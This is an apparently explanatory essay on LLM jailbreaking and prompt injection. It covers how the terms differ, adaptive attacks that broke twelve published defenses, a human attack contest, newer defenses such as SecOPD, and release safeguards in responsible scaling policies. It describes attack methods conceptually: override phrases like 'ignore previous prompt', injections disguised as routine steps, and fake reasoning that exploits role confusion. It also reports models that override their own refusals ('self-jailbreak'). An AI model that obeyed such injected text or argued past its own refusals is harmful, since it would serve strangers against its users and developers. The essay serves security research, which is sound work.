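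The hidden key is the better of the two proposals because it tests the attack algorithm and isn't presented as evidence about safety. The slur test relies on the hope that studying a toy problem will lead to progress on the real one. Goodfellow had the same hope for work on images and later agreed that it had not been met.

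## Where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection or misuse begins

A count of successful jailbreaks also depends on what people call a jailbreak. Many use the word interchangeably with "prompt injection", and some stretch it to cover any harmful use of a model. These problems differ in who has to fix them and who gets hurt.

### Two borrowed terms

iPhone owners popularized "jailbreaking" as a name for removing the limits Apple had built into the phone, for instance to install software from outside Apple's store. The word may go back further, to Unix systems, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a jail. Apple closed the holes in its updates and owners found new ones, much as OpenAI and the writers of DAN prompts did later. But an iPhone owner altered a device that he owned, while a ChatGPT user only affects a conversation on a company's computers.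 Somebody who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing is doing something closer to the original.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Developers were building applications on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by writing an instruction and attaching whatever the user typed. In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He instructed GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained a command to ignore that instruction and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside warned it in the instruction that the text might contain tricks.

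Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness in programs that use databases. Such a program builds a database command by joining its own code to text a user typed, such as a username. If the username contains a command, the database may carry it out. Programmers prevent this by sending the code and the username separately. Willison hoped developers could do the same with language models, but by April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible. A model receives the developer's instruction, the user's text and any marks separating them as one sequence of tokens.

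The company Preamble had already reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" ten days later. The public first used it for fun in mid-September, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. Users got the bot to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

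Academic papers appeared the same autumn. Willison's post links to one by Preamble, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested simple handwritten attacks on GPT-3, publishing their results 13 days before ChatGPT's release. (This Perez is not the one who led the Gopher study.) The attacks had two goals. "Goal hijacking" makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice instead of doing its job, and "prompt leaking" makes it reveal the application's hidden instructions (*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). The paper won an award for "adversarial robustness" at a machine learning safety workshop, according to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, so at least one group of specialists already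 counted handwritten prompts as part of adversarial machine learning.

### Willison's distinction

By March 2024, so many people were calling jailbreaking "prompt injection" that Willison doubted he could correct them. In a post collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), he still explained that jailbreaking attacks the safety rules built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere. Prompt injection can't happen without that combination.

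He cared about the distinction because the two attacks can do very different amounts of damage. In his view, the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, the model would help somebody commit a crime, though he knew of no real example. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. A translation app might reply in pirate slang, while an assistant that reads and sends email might forward a company's sales figures to a stranger who emailed it an instruction to do so.

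Willison also complained that confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection led people to dismiss defenses against injection as censorship. Even someone who wants a model that never refuses doesn't want it to obey strangers' emails. A jailbreaker is trying to get around the developer's rules, whereas the victim of a malicious email and the developer both want the model to ignore the attacker's instructions. The iPhone comparison works better here, since an owner who jailbreaks a phone doesn't want anyone else to control it.

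### Definitions that disagree

Official bodies have not adopted this division. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list for language models, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put jailbreaking under "direct" prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, which it has since revised. Willison (2024) called this classification a mistake.

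AI companies tend to use "prompt injection" more narrowly. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote in October 2025 that attackers hide instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources" to trick an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser. In May 2025 Anthropic described prompt injection as pop-ups, hidden text and similar content that steer a model away from "the user's original instructions" (quoted in Willison 2026). Neither description covers a user who attacks the application directly.

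The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines a jailbreak as an attack that makes a harmful request look harmless, and a prompt injection as one that makes the user's text look like an instruction from the system. The table applies each definition to three cases.

| Definition | User types a persona prompt | User makes a translation app write a poem instead | Web page carries hidden instructions |
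|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| NIST, January 2024 | Direct injection | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
| Willison | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection |
| *AI Safety Landscape* | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Injection |

Everyone agrees about the web page. The companies were describing a danger to agents rather than defining the term, so they might accept a broader meaning elsewhere. OWASP's grouping is also reasonable for a list of ways crafted text can change a model's behavior. It is less useful to a company choosing a product, because a filter sold as protection against "prompt injection" may have been trained only on jailbreaks. Willison's example is a filter that blocks a sentimental request for a napalm recipe but lets through the email asking for sales figures, which contains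 nothing offensive.

Even specialists have had to revise how they use the terms. An author at Learn Prompting admits to misunderstanding them until a discussion on X. Goodside had shown an attack written in invisible text, and Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was prompt injection.

### Three questions

Most cases become clear after asking who wrote the input, whose rule it broke, and who suffers as a result.

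| Case | Who wrote the input | Whose rule it broke | Who suffers | Best name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | The user | The model developer's | Other people if the answer is dangerous, otherwise perhaps the developer's reputation | Jailbreak |
| Poisoned web page | A stranger | The user's | The user | Indirect prompt injection |
| Leaked system prompt (the application's hidden instructions) | Usually the user | The application developer's | The application developer | Direct prompt injection |
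| Fine-tuning (further training) that removes refusals | Nobody, since the attacker changes the weights | The model developer's | Other people | Model tampering |
| Harmful project split into innocent requests | The user | The model developer's, if any safeguard covers the whole project | Other people | Jailbreak or misuse |
| Misuse that no safeguard forbids | The user | Nobody's, or only a written policy | Other people | Misuse |

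The first two questions usually settle the name, and the third shows how much the name matters. "Wrote" here includes copying a prompt someone else composed. A user who copies a DAN prompt from Reddit, unlike the victim of a poisoned web page, chose to send it and knew what it was for.

A project split across many questions is the hardest case to classify. If a developer monitors accounts for suspicious series of questions, a user who spreads the questions out to avoid detection is getting around a safeguard, so "jailbreak" fits. If the developer checks only one message at a time, it meant to allow every answer the user receives. A user could also split the questions between two companies' models, so that neither company could see the whole project.

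The last row covers more cases than it seems to, because a written policy is not a safeguard. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often needed no jailbreak to answer questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. People can also disagree about what a safeguard was meant to prevent. In June 2026, they disagreed over whether asking Claude Fable 5 to fix insecure code was a jailbreak or an intended use of the model.

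### Cases that are both, or neither

Some attacks use prompt injection to achieve a jailbreak. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its restrictions on generating images. Overriding those rules is prompt injection because the user is attacking a developer's text that has been combined with their own, and it is jailbreaking because it produces forbidden output. In May 2023 somebody set up a web page that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot return to "Sydney", a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress. A user who opened the page for that purpose was jailbreaking Bing with instructions that a stranger had written.

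The two kinds of attack may also exploit the same weakness. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested how models distinguish their own reasoning from a user's text. Applications label each, but the models seemed to rely more on writing style. If a user supported a forbidden request with a false justification written in the style of the model's reasoning, the model could treat it as its own conclusion. Rewriting the justification in another style, without changing its meaning, reduced the attack's average success rate from 61% to 10%. An attacker could presumably exploit the same weakness by writing a web page in an authoritative style.

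The same search methods also work for both jailbreaking and prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the defenses had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. So the three questions do not sort attacks by technique, and a researcher who knows how to search for jailbreaks is well prepared to search for prompt injections, and vice versa.

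Some attacks on agents are at the edge of prompt injection because they involve no injected instructions. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent to unpack an archive and run ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. He claimed that this worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) first classified the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it did not quite fit, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker.

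### Self-jailbreak

A reasoning model can give an unsafe answer without being tricked. Mao and colleagues describe one such failure, "self-jailbreak", in a 2026 paper in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The model correctly identifies a user's request as harmful in its private draft, but later reasoning in the same draft overrides that judgment, and the model gives an unsafe answer. Financial Express reports that the researchers propose a training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, that intervenes at several stages of the draft. In their tests, it improved the balance between safety and reasoning ability.

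"Failed refusal" would be a more accurate term than "jailbreak" here, because the request need not contain any disguise, persona or pressure, and the model itself supplies the argument for helping. The case still looks like the first row of the table, since the user wrote the input and the answer broke the developer's rule. It resembles Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, except for the source of the argument. In the role-confusion study, the attacker deliberately writes the false reasoning, but the failure is the same. A developer would therefore want to fix both problems, even though only one involves an attack.

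OpenAI has reported an odder case, which Willison calls a self-generated prompt injection. During training, a model working on a programming task summarized its progress so it could continue with less text. The summary included a paragraph, much like a persona prompt, that declared the model free of the roles that bind other chatbots. The model then went back to programming, and OpenAI saw no change in its behavior. This was neither an injection nor a jailbreak, because it had no outside author, broke no rule and had no victim, but a filter for persona prompts might well flag it.

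### Fixes, bounties and success rates

A model's developer can respond to a jailbreak with more safety training or better filters. A company that builds an application on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can limit the damage from an injection by restricting what the application may read, send or delete. Willison advises application developers to plan on the assumption that any untrusted text can take over the model.

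In July 2026, Ayush Paul reported that a web page could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its choice of which links to open. Anthropic fixed this by changing the browsing tool so that it no longer followed links found on the pages it had fetched. The fix did not require the model to get better at recognizing tricks. Correctly identifying an attack may help a report reach the right team, but Paul received no bounty because Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself.

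A success rate also means something different for each kind of attack. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 indirect injection attempts failed against three Claude models running in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. The test covered strangers trying to take over a user's agent, so it provides no evidence about whether the user could get weapons instructions from the same models.

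The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, an average of ten each. If all the attempts were independent, zero successes would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 0.4%. If attempts in the same scenario tend to fail together, it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios, which raises that limit to about 4%. Some developers report the share of attacks that failed instead of the share that worked. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 a score of 89% against prompt injection with safeguards on, so 11% of the attacks got through.

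## Why image-robustness researchers moved to language models

Researchers who had earlier worked on altered images wrote many of the best-known studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table lists some of these researchers, and each affiliation is followed by the year of the paper it comes from.

| Researcher | Work on images | Work on language models | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Broke ten methods for detecting altered images (2017) | Attacks on open chat models (2023) | Anthropic (2026) |
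| Florian Tramèr | Broke thirteen defenses with Carlini and others (2020) | The same 2023 study | ETH Zurich (2026) |
| Zico Kolter | Faster adversarial training (2020) | GCG, the suffix attack, with Matt Fredrikson and others (2023) | Carnegie Mellon University (2023) |
| Eric Wong | The same 2020 study | PAIR, with Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and others (2023) | University of Pennsylvania (2023) |
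| Maksym Andriushchenko and Francesco Croce | RobustBench, a leaderboard for image defenses (2020) | Jailbreaks by random search (2024) | EPFL, Switzerland (2024) |
| Leo Schwinn | Papers on adversarial robustness (2021 and 2022) | Attacks on open chat models, with Stephan Günnemann and others (2023) | Technical University of Munich (2023) |
| David Wagner | Broke image defenses with Carlini (2017 and 2018) | StruQ, a defense against prompt injection (2024) | University of California, Berkeley (2026) |
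| Alexey Kurakin | Adversarial examples in the physical world (2016) | Automated prompt injection (2026) | Google DeepMind (2026) |

The language-model papers in five of the eight rows appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. The table lists only people who moved, so it can't show what share of the field did. Work on images also continued. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a new image defense, which is listed in Gwern's bibliography *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, and Carlini published an attack on a different one.

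### Stated reasons and likely ones

Carlini's public explanation for changing employers is separate from his reasons for changing subjects. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced in March that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years and planned to spend a year at Anthropic. He intended to continue his research on adversarial machine learning, so he evidently saw his work on language models as part of the same field. In a short post about the move, also titled *Career Update*, Willison attributes it partly to difficulties in publishing research after Google merged two of its AI laboratories. He also quotes Carlini's argument that making language models safe will take a great deal of progress soon, and that researchers at different organizations need to discuss their work openly. Carlini stayed at Anthropic longer than planned, and in 2026 Willison mentioned a news report that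 Carlini was meeting US officials alongside Anthropic staff.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that millions of people were using chat assistants, so a faulty defense could do damage if a company relied on it. It also argued that open models deserved attention because someone who wants malware or propaganda can attack a downloaded model without using a company's service. Open models made experiments much easier, which probably attracted researchers too, but this is an inference.

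Nobody in the table gives boredom or failure as a personal reason for leaving image robustness. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described at length how progress on the image problem had stalled, but he did so to warn people working on language models that they might waste ten years in the same way.

The evidence that employers were interested is also indirect. A 2025 study of defenses that Carlini and Tramèr worked on had fourteen authors, nine of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Companies that sell chat models clearly wanted people who knew how to break them, but the affiliations don't show whether the jobs drew researchers to the subject or the companies hired people already working on it.

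### Carlini's warning

In the talk, Carlini told alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, that image classifiers had been unusually easy to test. A security specialist has to find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program one by one, but anyone who can compute a classifier's gradients can search for its errors automatically.

He expected defenses for language models to be much harder to test. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anybody knew how to do this for a language model. He granted that text might be easier to defend, since each position holds one of perhaps 100,000 tokens, while a picture can have a million continuously varying values. But without a proper way to test a defense, nobody would know if it had worked.

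He advised against pursuing any goal that includes the whole adversarial-example problem. He also defended studying attackers, even for people who worry mainly about accidents, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance.

### Methods that carried over

Researchers brought the public leaderboard with them. RobustBench ranks image defenses by how accurate they remain under a standard set of strong attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko, Tramèr and Wong later worked on JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark for chat models with shared requests, a shared judge and a public collection of attack prompts. Edoardo Debenedetti, who had contributed to RobustBench, led the work on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Leaderboards are less informative for language models because no standard automated attack is as dependable as the ones for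 images.

Researchers also carried adversarial training over from image models, using a language model as the attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker model and a defender model against each other, so the attacks change as the defender improves. The defender resisted PAIR, TAP and GCG better than the models it was compared with. Its advantage was largest against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts like those the attacker model had produced in training.

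A third import was randomized smoothing, which gives image classifiers a certificate. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. With two possible labels, the vote cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than:

certified size = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so no alteration with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can change the label.

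SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas published in 2023, applies the same idea to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority. A few wrong characters often disable a GCG suffix. If random changes disable a suffix 80% of the time, the model will refuse most of five copies about 94% of the time.

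The defense depends on that fragility, but a persona prompt is ordinary English, which a model can usually read despite typos. In tests by Shen and colleagues, typos even helped some handwritten jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues list random changes to prompts among the defenses whose security nobody can properly quantify.

### Certificates without a bounded attacker

A jailbreaker can replace the whole prompt, so a robustness certificate for a chat model cannot be based simply on a limit to the size of the change. It has to be based on some other limit on the attacker, which real attackers can ignore.

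Schwinn and colleagues demonstrated this in October 2023. A month after GCG appeared, another group had published a certified defense against it. The defense cuts each prompt into every substring and uses a second model to check whether any of them is harmful. However long the suffix, one of the substrings is the original request without it, so adding a suffix provably cannot hide a request that the second model would flag without the suffix.

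Schwinn and colleagues replaced the harmful words in the request with vague ones, then used GCG to find a suffix that made the model begin its answer with the harmful version of the request. The second model flagged neither the vague request nor the suffix. The proof was still correct, but it assumed that an attacker would always include a recognizably harmful request. They gave only one example, and the model's answer was partly garbled, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but not that an attacker would get anything useful.

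Schwinn and colleagues wrote the paper mainly to warn that language-model research was about to repeat the faulty evaluations of earlier image research. They asked researchers to state exactly what an attacker could do, including which parts of the prompt the attacker controlled, how many tokens the attacker could change, and whether the attacker had the model's weights. They recommended keeping these limits as loose as possible, because a defense built against a tightly restricted attacker tends to fail when the limits change.

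### Why gradient search lost its lead

The same paper shows that gradient attacks still work well when the attacker doesn't have to produce text. An attacker who has the weights can adjust the embeddings directly, as if they were pixels. On Meta's Llama 2 chat model, this made the model begin its response to every harmful request in the test with an agreeable phrase, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. GCG, which has to find actual tokens, tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all.

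Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that image researchers had it unusually easy. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks with the help of software, but on image classifiers a simple program could beat any human attacker. When researchers turned to language models, they expected the same and built more gradient attacks. These were slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and skilled people writing prompts by trial and error regularly did better.

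Many defenders then tested their work on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image research ten years earlier. Schwinn and colleagues had warned about almost exactly this problem.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses to show how misleading such tests were, using jailbreaks against two and prompt injection against the other ten.

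The researchers used four kinds of attack. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections, guided by the target's replies and by scores from a second model. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model makes five successive attempts at each task in each of 32 separate sessions, and training adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. They used the third kind, a gradient attack called GCG, against only one defense. The fourth was a contest for human attackers. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

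| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
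| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
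| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | Search | 95% |

The rates for the four filters are from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how MELON works; the rate was 76% without that knowledge. GCG was tested only against RPO and succeeded 96% of the time.

By contrast, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. Many of the new injections presented the malicious action as a routine step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so nothing in them looked like an attack. Prompt Sandwiching emphasizes the user's request, which doesn't help when the injected instruction is presented as serving that request.

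The results were weaker on one of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the 80 scenarios with no added defense, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard, and 81% with Protect AI. The paper's statement that instructions such as Spotlighting add no robustness is therefore too strong for this model. The attack was limited to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues believe a higher limit would have raised the rates, but they did not test this. Fixed attacks had scored zero on GPT-5 Mini in every case, so even here, tests that used them had missed most of the weakness.

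Some of the defenses also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a defense and only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. The "12 of 12" result doesn't cover every kind of defense, because the study left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. It excluded them since the attacks would have failed by design in most scenarios, though such systems can only do a limited range of tasks.

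### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to encounter while working, then watched its reasoning and actions as it read. They did not know which defense, if any, was running. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, to encourage short and inventive attacks.

Together, the contestants beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios on which the search attack was also tested. The search attack succeeded in 69% of those. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them might have tried a scenario that the search attack attempted only once. Comparing the search attack with individuals is fairer, but only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The results support the claim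 that the best people still beat this attack, but not by much.

Most individual attempts failed. With MELON running, only 0.4% of submissions worked against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. For GPT-5, the rate on one task was 0.0% with or without a filter, although that could still include a few successes among thousands of tries. Some rates were higher with a defense present. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker that much, so the difference may come from who entered each challenge and what they had already learned. The contest is good evidence that every defended system could be broken, but it doesn't reliably measure how much each defense helped.

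### Defenders' replies

Wagner, who had helped Carlini break image defenses, had since worked on the defenses StruQ and MetaSecAlign. His group at Berkeley accepted the result. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) say that models trained to resist prompt injection still fail against adaptive attacks nearly 100% of the time. They blame the training, which graded each answer as a whole, even when the model did what the user wanted and then obeyed the attacker in the last sentence.

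SecOPD grades every token. The model in training reads a document containing an injected instruction, while a frozen copy of the original model reads the same document without it. The feedback on each token is:

log P(token, according to the frozen copy) − log P(token, according to the model in training)

If an injection raises a word's probability to 0.5 in the model being trained, but the frozen copy gives it 0.001, the feedback is about −6.2, and training makes the word less likely. Peng and colleagues tested the result with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defense. The attacks succeeded on 94.0% of examples against MetaSecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. The defended model remained about as good at ordinary tasks. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that training can make a model much more secure, but they do not claim to have solved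 the problem. They tested SecOPD on agents only with fixed attacks.

In *RAISED* (2026), another team reports that PISmith's attacker kept scoring zero on most combinations of model and defense, so it had nothing to learn from. The team did not present this as a success for its own defense, reasoning that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness. The same caution applies to SecOPD's 9.0%, although PISmith did work on the three other models in that test.

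Smaller studies from 2026 also found that fixed attacks understate the risk. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged over several defenses on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets the developer knows in advance, but one that recognizes any harmful answer would be much harder to write.

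### When the attacker is a stronger model

People may already be losing the lead they held in 2025. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that injections collected in a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those were old attacks reused on new models, so people may still be able to find new ones that work.

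Kurakin and colleagues had 16 agents work on each attack in teams, sharing notes and their best attempts, with at most 320 tries in total. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. This tested whether a model could ignore a stranger's instruction even when it didn't look dangerous. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting in 66 of 100 scenarios, while three leading open models each resisted in only one.

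Resistance depended heavily on which model was attacking. Within 150 tries, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 82% of the time when the attackers were copies of itself, but only 31% when they were copies of Gemini 4 Argon. Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models but failed against its own copies in 13% of scenarios. A defense that passes an adaptive test this year may therefore fail the same test next year because a better model is running the attack.

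Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, so these figures do not describe Google's products. They also ran a smaller test with malicious goals and the filters on, using a weaker attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash with about 25 tries per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 2 of 80 for the only adaptive attack whose code they could obtain. Most teams keep their attack code private to prevent misuse, so defenders who want a strong adaptive test usually have to build the attacker first.

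## From embarrassing outputs to catastrophic misuse

At first, the companies that sell chat models wanted to stop jailbreaks mostly to protect their reputations. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had tied the release of their most capable models to safeguards against misuse that could kill thousands of people, so a jailbreak could in principle delay a product's release.

### Tay and Bing Chat

One of the best-known early embarrassments was Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages. Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016, and two days later its head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

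In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In a conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, according to Fortune (2023). In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed conversations of 15 or more questions, in which users could provoke replies that did not fit its "designed tone". The company soon limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

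Microsoft's public explanation addressed the chatbot's tone, not whether anyone could use its answers to do something dangerous. The five-question limit was also blunt, since it shortened conversations for all users even though Microsoft thought most of them would never see the problem.

### Two kinds of risk in one document

OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model. The card covers twelve kinds of risk, including false statements, biased answers, economic effects and weapons, without ranking them.

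OpenAI's "harmful content" category covered advice or encouragement for self-harm, graphic material, harassment and hate, help with planning violence, and instructions for finding illegal content. The company built automated tests for some of these, including hate speech and self-harm advice.

To assess weapons risks, OpenAI relied on experts, who put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would help people without scientific training the most. But many of GPT-4's answers, especially the long ones, were vague, impractical or wrong, and the experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. Building a weapon also requires materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to obtain. On cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short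 programs and draft convincing phishing emails, but it was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws it found.

A jailbreak of GPT-4 might produce an insult or save someone a few hours of work on a weapons project. OpenAI trained the model to refuse both kinds of request, but the GPT-4 system card doesn't indicate that the model had to reach any particular level of jailbreak resistance for weapons.

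### Safeguards as a condition of release

Anthropic (2023) set such a level in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" caused directly by a model. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help.

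Anthropic decided to judge a model's level by what it could do with its refusals removed. Somebody who stole the weights could almost certainly undo the safety training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train, so refusals were not evidence that a model was harmless. Before release, however, world-class experts would have to attack the product with all its safeguards running and "fail to elicit information" that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. It also promised to fix newly reported jailbreaks promptly, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur.

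In its summary of the policy, Anthropic contrasted this with a mere promise to do red-teaming. A company that only promises to test can find a serious jailbreak and release the model anyway. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to delay the release, which gave it a commercial reason to pay for research on stopping jailbreaks.

OpenAI made a similar commitment in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place. A revised version from April 2025 has two main levels. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

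Anthropic's commitment has since become looser. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around published safety goals and reports on its models' risks. That April, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), which suggests that pausing is now more of a choice than it was. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has the notes on ASLs in an appendix. Meanwhile, frameworks of this kind had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

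### From biology to hacking

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. Both companies acted as a precaution because they could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first programming model, and the first model of any kind, that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). That September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

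The 2023 policy named weapons and cyberattacks, but Anthropic had chosen to work on biological weapons first. Models were still poor at hacking then. As they improved, cyberattacks became the more immediate worry, partly because they lack the obstacle that OpenAI's experts had noted for weapons. Someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs a laboratory, but an agent that can find a flaw in a program may also be able to write and run the attack.

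Hacking help is also harder to forbid without blocking legitimate work. In one example in the GPT-4 system card, the model lists the security flaws in a piece of code. The list a programmer needs to fix the code is also what an attacker needs to break in. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 centered on a request of this type. Biology has the same problem, but far fewer people have an ordinary reason to ask about pathogens than about software flaws.

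Biology did not drop off the list. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

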